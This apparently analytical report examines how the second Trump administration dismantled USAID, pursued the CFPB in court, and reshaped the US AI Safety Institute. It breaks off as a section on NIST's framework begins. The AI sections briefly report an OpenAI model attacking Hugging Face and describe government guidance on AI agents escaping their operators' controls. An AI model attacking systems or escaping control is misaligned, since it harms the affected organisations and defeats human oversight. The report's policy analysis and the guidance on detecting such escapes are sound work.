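Tony Abbott needed the Australian Senate's consent to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, and he never got it. An American president faces a similar obstacle, because only Congress can repeal an agency's statute. Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has tried to dismantle several agencies without repealing their statutes. It dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, in less than six months. Its attempt to shrink the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders and other financial firms, has been in the courts for almost two years.

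### Six tools and their legal limits

A government that wants an agency to stop working can start by cutting its staff. Federal law lets agencies lay people off in bulk through a reduction in force, normally with 60 days' notice and some preference for keeping veterans and long-serving employees. Few statutes set a minimum staff size, which is why the EPA could lose so many people in 2025. The main limit is that an agency must keep enough people to perform its statutory duties. Dismissed employees usually have to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had too few members to issue final decisions from April to October 2025, after Trump dismissed one member and another retired.

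A president can also remove an agency's leaders. Congress protected the members of many commissions by allowing the president to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed dozens of protected officials in his second term. The Court has now overruled its 1935 decision.

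Dismissals can leave a board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to make decisions. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, needs three of its five members. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left it with two, and it could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members that December. The law does little to prevent this, because no deadline requires a president to fill the seats.

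Stop-work orders and contract cancellations take effect faster than layoffs. The government can end most federal contracts for its own convenience if it pays the contractor's costs so far. The contractor can claim money but usually can't force the government to keep buying. Grant recipients have little more security. In two interim orders in 2025, both decided 5–4, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot normally restore a grant.

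Withholding money that Congress has appropriated is legally riskier. After Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money back for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. But a president can send the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up, which is called a pocket rescission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) regards this as illegal. The Act allows GAO's head to sue for the release of withheld money, but this has happened only once, in 1975.

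The last tool is to move an agency's work elsewhere. A president can no longer do this by reorganisation plan, and a duty Congress has assigned to a named official legally stays with that official. However, a president can take back powers an agency holds only by delegation, and agencies can agree to pay each other to run programmes. In November 2025 the Education Department used such agreements to hand much of its work to the Labor Department and others.

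Nixon tried a combination of these tools in 1973 against the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency. He requested no further money for it from Congress, and his acting director, Howard Phillips, began closing it before Congress had decided. A federal court ruled that Phillips had to keep running programmes that Congress had authorised, and later that he held his post illegally because Nixon had not submitted his name to the Senate. The office lasted until Congress replaced it in 1975.

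### How USAID lost its staff and its work

John F. Kennedy set up USAID by executive order in 1961. In 1998 Congress gave the president a brief chance to abolish it and declared that otherwise it would exist as an agency within the executive branch. Spending laws also required the administration to consult and notify congressional committees before reorganising it. In fiscal year 2023 USAID managed more than $40 billion and had a workforce of over 10,000.

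USAID's legal position was weaker than its recognition in the 1998 law suggests. Congress had given most of the powers over foreign aid to the president, who delegated them, and the law put USAID's administrator under the authority of the secretary of state. The law also gave the agency few duties that no other body could perform.

On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Four days later the State Department told organisations with aid contracts or grants to stop work. In early February staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, took control of USAID's computer systems, and the administration closed the agency's headquarters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio became USAID's acting head.

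A federal judge, Carl Nichols, temporarily stopped the administration from putting most USAID staff on leave. He lifted that order on 21 February because he thought disputes about federal jobs probably belonged before specialised employment boards. Two days later the administration put nearly all of USAID's direct employees on leave and announced about 1,600 layoffs in the United States. On 10 March Rubio said the government had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts, and that the State Department would run the rest.

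Another judge, Theodore Chuang, found on 18 March 2025 that the way Musk's team had closed USAID probably violated the Constitution. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. That day, the State Department told Congress that it would absorb the agency's remaining work and eliminate nearly all its posts. The transfer took effect on 1 July, and the State Department still runs what is left.

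Aid organisations had more success in recovering money for work they had already done. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to pay them, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to block his order. They did much worse at protecting future spending. Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid in July at Trump's request, and in late August Trump tried to cancel another $4.9 billion through a pocket rescission. Ali ordered the administration to spend the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion, which expired four days later.

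USAID's budget was about four times the EPA's, but its spending gave it less political protection. Most of the people who benefited lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. The American charities and firms that ran the programmes had good reason to defend the agency, but many depended on its payments, so the freeze on those payments forced them to lay off staff just as they needed to organise and sue.

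### The fight over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave it powers that seven agencies had previously shared. Its founders expected opposition and insulated it. The president could remove its director only for cause during a five-year term. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a cap set in law, so it did not need a yearly appropriation. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection from removal in 2020 but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

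The arrangement still depended on the director asking for the money. In 2018 Trump's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing for one quarter and ran the bureau from its reserves.

Trump dismissed the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025. Within a week Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head. He told staff to stop almost all work and informed the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money. The employees' union and other plaintiffs sued on 9 February, according to the docket of *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026) in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The table shows the case's progress through the courts.

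| Date | Event | Effect on layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | Judge Amy Berman Jackson issues a preliminary injunction | Blocked |
| 17 April 2025 | After an appeals panel partly suspends the injunction, the bureau sends layoff notices to more than 1,500 people | Jackson stops them the next day |
| 28 April 2025 | The panel withdraws its permission for layoffs | Blocked |
| 15 August 2025 | A panel cancels the injunction, 2–1, but delays the effect of its ruling | Still blocked |
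| 17 December 2025 | The full D.C. Circuit cancels the August ruling and agrees to rehear the case | Blocked |
| 19 June 2026 | The full court sends a revised layoff plan to Jackson to consider | Blocked |
| 10 July 2026 | Jackson pauses her review at both sides' request | Blocked during the pause |

The layoff notices of April 2025 would have left the CFPB with about 200 employees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Consumer watchdog agency begins sweeping layoffs and changes in operations*. Jackson had found that the administration probably had no authority to eliminate a body that Congress had required to exist and to carry out specific tasks. The August panel disagreed, holding that claims about lost jobs had to go through the civil service's own appeals system, according to Mealey's *En Banc Rehearing Granted After Split D.C. Circuit Rules On CFPB Firings* (2026). It also objected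 that the union had combined many separate decisions into a single shutdown plan, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

The outcome of this disagreement could determine how much a statute protects an agency. Dismissing one team or cancelling one contract rarely breaks a law. If judges must review each step separately, an administration could dismantle an agency without making a decision that a court would strike down. The full D.C. Circuit had not ruled on this point when it sent the revised plan back to Jackson.

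In July 2025 Congress also cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half, from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Congress used a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so the CFPB's separate funding had never protected its budget from a hostile Congress.

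The Justice Department then advised Vought that he could not lawfully request operating funds, according to Mondaq's *Circuit Court Grants Union's Request for En Banc Rehearing*. It argued that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Federal Reserve was losing money. After Jackson ruled that the bureau had to request the money it needed for its duties, the bureau received $145 million for the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* reports that Vought asked for only $75.8 million for the next quarter. The administration warned that without layoffs the bureau could run out of cash as soon as October.

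The CFPB's revised plan would keep about 556 employees. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) puts the earlier workforce at 1,723 and the number when the bureau submitted the plan at 1,174. The plan would cut about two-thirds of the original staff, or just over half of the staff remaining at submission. Enforcement would shrink from 137 people to 50. The bureau justifies the plan partly by its lower funding cap, so Congress's decision on the cap has given the administration a better legal argument for cutting staff.

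Much of the bureau's work stopped without any layoffs. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of financial firms and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, the bureau had started one case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past. Courts rarely order an agency to bring a case, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that decisions not to enforce a law are normally for the agency alone to make.

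According to Banking Dive, Vought told Congress that the bureau had dropped cases based on "novel legal theories" and now concentrated on identifiable victims and measurable harm, letting states lead where they were already acting. An incoming administration is entitled to set such priorities, but it is harder to see the changes as only a shift in priorities because Vought has also said publicly that he wants to dismantle the agency (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, who are his political opponents, estimate that his decisions have cost consumers $26.5 billion, but that figure includes the expected effects of repealed rules.

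Vought ran the CFPB for about 18 months without Senate confirmation for the post. The law normally limits acting heads to 210 days, but a pending nomination extends that limit. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, one of Vought's aides. A CFPB spokesperson confirmed that this was a "technical" move to keep Vought in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump taps new CFPB nominee as Vought aims to ax agency* (2025). The Senate returned the nomination in January without acting on it, which let Vought stay until 1 August. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* that the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, then took over as acting director.

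Trump's next nominee, Brian Johnson, was an executive at the bank Capital One and a former deputy director of the CFPB. At his hearing in July 2026, Johnson called the bureau "a creature of statute" and said he did not intend to eliminate it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026). A Senate committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 in September. The pause in the layoff case lasts until 60 days after his confirmation or 3 January 2027, whichever comes first, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026).

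The table applies the six survival measures to both agencies in late 2026.

| Measure | USAID | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Partial: a 1998 law recognised it, but the State Department has absorbed it | Full |
| Budget | Low: remaining aid money goes through the State Department | Low: cap cut by nearly half |
| Staff and leadership | None as a working agency | Low: almost 40% of staff gone by July 2026, a series of acting directors |
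| Function | Low: 83% of programmes cancelled in early 2025 | Low: one new enforcement case, though it still handles complaints |
| Independence | None | Low: the White House budget director ran it until August 2026 |
| Published output | Low | Partial: 67 policies withdrawn by May 2026 |

### Which Supreme Court rulings are final

Most of the Supreme Court's rulings on these disputes have been interim. The Court decides whether a lower court's order should apply while a case continues, usually after short written arguments and sometimes without giving reasons.

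| Date | Case | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* | Government must pay for completed aid work | Interim |
| 8 April 2025 | *OPM v. AFGE* | Government need not reinstate about 16,000 dismissed probationary workers | Interim |
| 22 May 2025 | *Trump v. Wilcox* | Dismissed members of two labour boards stay out of office during their lawsuits | Interim |
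| 8 July 2025 | *Trump v. AFGE* | Agencies may go ahead with mass layoffs under a presidential order | Interim |
| 14 July 2025 | *McMahon v. New York* | Education Department may dismiss nearly 1,400 people | Interim |
| 26 September 2025 | *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* | Government may withhold about $4 billion in aid | Interim |
| 29 June 2026 | *Trump v. Slaughter* | President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will | Final |
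| 29 June 2026 | *Trump v. Cook* | Federal Reserve governor keeps her post | Interim request |

In *Trump v. AFGE*, the Court thought the president's general order was probably lawful but took no view on any particular agency's layoffs. In the September ruling, it said the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the kind of suit aid groups had brought. If that view becomes final, the head of the GAO may be the only person able to enforce the Act directly. The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal.

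An interim ruling can decide in practice whether a public body survives. Staff who lose their jobs find other work, and expired funding does not come back if the government later loses. USAID would have been very hard to rebuild by the time its defenders could have won a final judgment.

Lawyers describe *Trump v. Cook* differently. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection against dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let Lisa Cook argue her case. According to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the Court was considering a request to remove her while her lawsuit continued. The ruling is therefore better evidence that the Federal Reserve is a special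 case than a guide to what counts as a good reason for dismissal.

### The argument from presidential accountability

The administration's case in *Trump v. Slaughter* began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive power" to a single president. The administration argued that officials who use this power answer to voters only through the president, so if a commissioner can ignore the president, voters who dislike the commission's decisions have nobody to hold responsible. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of six, accepted this reasoning. He held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its members.

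Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that the framers disagreed about it. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why the majority's principle should apply to the FTC but not to the Federal Reserve, which the majority had exempted because of its distinct history.

Another objection is that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the dissenters both suggested this. Congress could take the powers back, but Gorsuch expected presidents to veto any attempt. The ruling therefore leaves the president with powers that earlier Congresses had meant for independent commissions.

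The argument is stronger on who should direct an agency than on whether the agency must continue. Members of Congress are elected too, and voters can hold them responsible for the statutes that create agencies. A president who replaces a commissioner still carries out the statute, but one who dismisses every commissioner and appoints no replacements comes close to repealing it without Congress. *Slaughter* did not decide whether that is lawful.

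### How much protection a statute still gives

Lewis's estimate that a statute halves an agency's risk of closure is based on data that end in 1997. Before then, presidents seldom tried to close a statutory agency without Congress, and Nixon lost in court when he did. Two prominent cases are not enough to replace the estimate, but they weaken an assumption behind it, that a hostile president will accept the need to go through Congress. The estimate now looks too optimistic for an agency that a president badly wants to close.

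Protection against dismissal has lost most of its value. The Congressional Research Service says the removal rules of dozens of commissions now have weak legal support. Limits on how many members can come from one party also lose much of their effect, because a president can dismiss members from the other party and leave their seats empty. The Court's ruling is less clear about bodies that only advise or do research, because it did not define the limits of executive power.

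The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Such a rule would restrain a president who wants to use a commission aggressively, but it would help one who wants the commission to do nothing, because dismissing a few members would stop it from acting.

Specific statutory duties gave the CFPB more protection than USAID had. The 1998 law recognised USAID, but the CFPB's statute gave the bureau itself a list of tasks, so Jackson could ask whether 200 people were enough to perform them. The administration responded with a plan to keep 556. The timing also helped, because the union sued while most employees were still in their jobs and won an injunction within seven weeks. At USAID, no lasting court order stopped the administration from putting staff on leave before it cancelled most programmes.

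The Senate was a further obstacle because Republicans, who controlled it in 2025 and 2026, lacked the 60 votes that most bills need. They could cut the CFPB's funding cap through the budget process but could not easily repeal its statute. The need for a confirmed director also mattered, because the administration agreed to let Johnson reconsider the layoffs before acting on them.

Congress supervised the administration much less closely than it had supervised the EPA in 1982 and 1983. The five legislators who requested GAO's first review of the CFPB were all Democrats in the minority, so they lacked the subpoena power that had helped force out Anne Gorsuch. The bureau refused to meet GAO's auditors for that review, citing the lawsuit.

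Court orders also did little to keep employees from leaving. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the CFPB lost 679 people, almost 40% of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures. An agency can win its case and still need years to recruit replacements, particularly if applicants expect the next hostile president to try to dismantle it again.

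## Judging the US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The CFPB's employees could go to court because Congress had given the bureau a list of tasks. The US AI Safety Institute had no statute, so the second Trump administration could have closed it with an order from the commerce secretary. Instead the administration kept it, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is still part of NIST, but it has a different purpose and much less freedom to publish.

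### Founding and early work

Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI. The order gave NIST new work on testing and guidance, much of which went to the institute. But the department had created the institute by its own decision, so when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the institute lost some of its tasks but stayed in place.

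Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, joined that spring as head of AI safety. The institute had an initial budget of $10 million, and more than 280 organisations had joined its research consortium by December 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

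The institute had no power to demand access to a model, so it relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests on one new model from each company. NIST also lists among the institute's work two early drafts of guidance on managing the risks of advanced models.

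### The risk after January 2025

The institute fits the earlier example of a body that a department set up on its own authority in 2023. Under Lewis's model, such a body has a 28% chance of being closed over four years, or about 8% a year.

With an 8% risk of being closed each year, the institute had about an 85% chance of lasting until December 2026. The chance falls to about 75% if we include Lewis's estimates of the added risk under Republican presidents and in the first year of an administration. Its survival so far is therefore the more likely outcome even for a poorly protected body, and doesn't need a special explanation. These figures are rough because Lewis's data leave out most offices as small as this one.

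The early signs were still bad. Kelly left in February 2025. That month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI race, and the administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation. News outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, most of them recent hires. Dismissals on that scale would have badly damaged an institute barely a year old, but they did not happen.

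### No duties that anyone could enforce

No statute described the institute's work, so the commerce secretary could rewrite its mission. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, saying that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute's early documents had covered risks to individual rights as well as to national security and public safety. Under its new mission, the institute would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

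NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the rest of the mission. The institute is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It should also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The second renaming seems to have changed only the vocabulary, since the closing items on an older copy of the page are the same except that they say "AI" instead of "SI".

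This is a clear case of conversion, though a milder one than the new name suggests. The 2024 tests had already covered whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the technical staff could continue much of their work. Hacker expects open revision or abolition where a policy is easy to both replace and redirect, as the institute was, and Lutnick chose revision.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the institute the additional tasks of working with American developers and studying Chinese models. Khanna (2026) quotes an instruction to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". That September the institute reported on several DeepSeek models and found significant security weaknesses. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi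 K2 Thinking* called the model the most capable from China at its release, though behind the leading American ones.

An action plan is a statement of policy, so nobody can sue if the government stops following it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained in August 2026 that the latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The key findings in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) support the complaint, since they cover only capabilities, safeguards and security. Khanna could do little more than ask Lutnick for an answer by 1 September, whereas an environmental group can ask a judge for an order when the EPA misses a deadline.

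### A small but steady budget

Congress gave the institute $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was a small part of NIST's budget, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, puts at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research that covered the institute's $10 million.

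The institute also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the loan covers two years, so it puts the institute's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Reports that put the year's funding at only $10 million leave out the loan.

The institute has avoided the deep cuts that the administration proposed for the EPA, but its budget has most of the warning signs drawn from the OTA's closure. The loan gives it a temporary second source of money.

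Other bodies could also claim to do the institute's work. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of advanced models' cyber abilities. In July NIST announced a separate testing programme, AITE, in which developers submit models for evaluation on private datasets (Defense One, 2026). Neither programme covers everything the institute does, but that may not protect it, since Ron Packard needed only a plausible substitute when he persuaded Congress to close the OTA.

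### Defenders without a veto

The institute has a wider range of supporters than the OTA had. Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work had 26 signatories, including universities, safety groups, the software company Workday and the Software & Information Industry Association. None of the leading model developers signed in its own name, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that OpenAI has separately asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

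Both parties in Congress also support the institute. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write it into law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the institute will eventually need about $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, also wants to increase its funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that more money would help the institute recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

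None of these supporters could have stopped Lutnick from closing the institute. Closing it required no legislative vote, unlike closing Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation, so they could only make closure embarrassing or bargain over other bills. AI companies would also lose less than the finance corporation's borrowers, because the British institute or private evaluators can test their models.

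A letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, shows the strength and limits of this support. Senator Budd's office (2026) released it on 26 June, after reports that officials had told the institute to stop publishing test results. Budd praised the institute's research on Chinese models and asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible". Two assessments of Chinese models came out in July, but there is no evidence that his letter prompted them.

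### What changed in 2026 without a new law

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, and dropped him within days. Reports differ on why. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had decided to go in another direction, and sources who said Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The Post's account is plausible because the administration was in open dispute with the company.

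Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took the job instead but resigned after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios on 20 July that his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The institute still had no permanent director when the Associated Press story appeared on 8 November.

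In May the department announced renegotiated testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month it removed the part of its website that described them without explanation, according to Transformer. Outsiders could then no longer check what the companies had agreed to. The agreements may have remained in force, and two of Transformer's sources said the institute was still testing new models in July.

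The restriction on publishing came in June. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to stop publishing while the government carried out the 2 June order. It also reports that the institute had already published more than 40 model evaluations, but NIST lists only a handful, so the figure probably includes tests the institute never made public.

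The table shows the institute's main publications before and after the halt.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Test of a Chinese model |
| 17 July | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Test of a Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the British institute | Test of a Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents, with the NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance |
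| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities | Voluntary guidance, open for comment |

The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". The institute resumed reports on Chinese models within weeks and still issues guidance. However, NIST's list of AI updates includes no new model assessment between the end of July and early December. The institute published two full assessments of new American models in 2024 but has published none under either of its new names.

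The institute's reports use American models for comparison. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, which probably required the companies' help. So the institute seems to have kept its access to American models after June, though it published little of what it learned.

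The institute also had little influence on the government's biggest AI decisions that summer. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which made the company take them offline. Transformer reports that the institute seems to have tested one of the models days earlier and that Fall received a technical briefing, but that the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. The institute had just as little influence when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

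Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Lutnick signing the letter on Anthropic and negotiating abroad while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Amazon contacted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, when it was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models. This is a poor result for an office whose mission is to be industry's main point of contact.

The institute's formal mission, unchanged since 2025, gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. As the government moves more testing into classified programmes, the institute's share of the work may shrink even if nobody amends the mission. That would be drift, and outsiders would struggle to detect it because they can't see the classified tests.

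### Reporting to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute had its new name by early October. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a more important change, in which three senior officials from the institute would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither story describes a formal transfer of the institute out of NIST.

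Critics worry that the White House could now soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. They have some evidence, because Cairncross was among the officials who reportedly stopped the institute from publishing in June. But the halt also shows that the White House could control the institute's publications before the reporting line changed. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months earlier, according to a Commerce official cited in the Reuters report. The new arrangement therefore probably formalised a loss of independence that had mostly happened already.

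Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the change. The events of June give this explanation some support, since officials made the decision largely without the institute even though it had tested the models in question. Kratsios has also said publicly that the institute needs more resources.

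Influence of this kind depends heavily on who holds which job. Axios reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent were in conflict over AI policy and that several White House advisers were leaving. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. That may have weakened the two officials the institute's staff now report to. But Kratsios and Cairncross hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so Congress can still question them about the institute.

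So far there is more evidence of lost independence than of greater influence. The institute's budget has not visibly grown since October, and no major decision is publicly known to have been based on its tests. The best sign of independence would be a published report whose findings about an American model caused trouble for the model's maker or for the White House.

### Scores on the six measures

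The scores use January 2025, just before the change of government, as the baseline.

| Measure | January 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Full: created by the department, with no statute | Full: renamed, still in NIST | Full: renamed again, still in NIST |
| Budget | Full: $10 million a year | Full: $10 million a year | Full: $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
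| Staff and leadership | Full: founding director and technical team in place | Partial: founding director gone | Partial: no permanent director at last report, some departures |
| Function | Full: tests models and writes safety guidance | Partial: tests models, with a narrower mission | Partial: still tests models, but with little effect on major decisions |
| Independence | Partial: published tests of American models, but had no legal protection | Partial: published mostly on subjects that suited the administration | Low: White House stopped some publications and now oversees senior staff |
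| Published output | Full: joint tests and draft guidance | Partial: reports on Chinese models, but none on new American ones | Partial: guidance continues, no model assessment listed since July |

The staff score for 2026 is uncertain because no public count shows how many people have left. The Associated Press mentions departures, but Transformer wrote in July that the institute was widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Christiano was still head of AI safety then.

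Function is also hard to score, because a founder who wanted the government to be able to test advanced models could reasonably call 2026 a success, while one who wanted the public to know the results would probably call it a failure.

The new guidance makes the change of purpose look less complete than it did in 2025. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with AI agents that escape their operators' controls without anyone telling them to. It recommends ways to detect such behaviour, shut it down, notify the government and share information with the public. This is close to what the institute's founders meant by safety, although the institute's name no longer includes the word. The draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) also continues work from 2024.

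### Why the administration did not close it

The institute's small size is a weak explanation for its survival. In early 2025 the same administration tried to shut down several very small bodies, including the Inter-American Foundation, which gives grants to community groups in Latin America. Lewis found no clear effect of size on survival, and the OTA was closed even though it was small. Obscurity is a weak explanation too, because Lutnick gave the institute a new mission within five months.

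Support from both parties probably helped, but its role is easy to overstate. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that when the institute was first renamed, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the decision reflected support from legislators, industry and the public. Carson's group lobbies for the institute, so he had a reason to say this. Much of the strongest evidence, including the committee's unanimous vote and Budd's letter, dates from a year after Lutnick decided to keep the institute, so congressional support explains the steady budget better than it explains his decision.

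AI companies had a clearer interest in keeping a single technical office in Washington. They would rather explain their models to one group of specialists than to several agencies with different demands, and the institute could not fine them or block a release. If the administration kept the institute mainly for the companies' benefit, we would expect it to protect private testing and care less about public reports, and this is roughly what happened. The explanation fits 2026 less well, because the White House reportedly removed a director for having worked at a leading AI company, and the most serious disputes with companies went to cabinet members.

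The move towards security and competition with China fits the evidence better. Lutnick announced the new mission at the same time as the decision to keep the institute, which suggests that one depended on the other. The Action Plan then gave the institute work the administration wanted done on Chinese models, and reports on those models were the first assessments to reappear after the June halt. Lutnick may have already decided to keep the institute for other reasons and used the new mission to make this acceptable to his party. Even then, the change of purpose would have removed a reason to close it.

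Rising AI capabilities gave any government a reason to want skilled testers, whatever it thought of the institute's founders. That reason was modest in June 2025 and much stronger a year later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the next day Obernolte cited the incident as a reason to strengthen the institute. However, a government that needs testing does not necessarily need this institute to do it, and the June order gave the new classified work to other agencies.

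The change of mission therefore best explains the institute's survival in 2025, and growing demand for testing best explains it in 2026. Both gave the government a reason to want the institute's staff and skills, but not to let the staff publish freely. The administration has been willing to pay for the testing while limiting what the public learns from it.

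## Judging NIST's AI guidance and the Commerce reporting requirement

The second Trump administration also inherited two AI measures at the Commerce Department. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance, is still in use almost four years after its publication. The requirement that developers of the most powerful AI models report to the department ended on Trump's first day back in office.

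NIST's framework had firmer backing than the reporting requirement, although it looked weaker because voluntary guidance is normally the easiest kind of measure to undo. Congress had ordered NIST to write the framework, whereas the reporting requirement depended on a presidential order and on a rule that the Commerce Department never finished.

### A voluntary framework with a statute behind it

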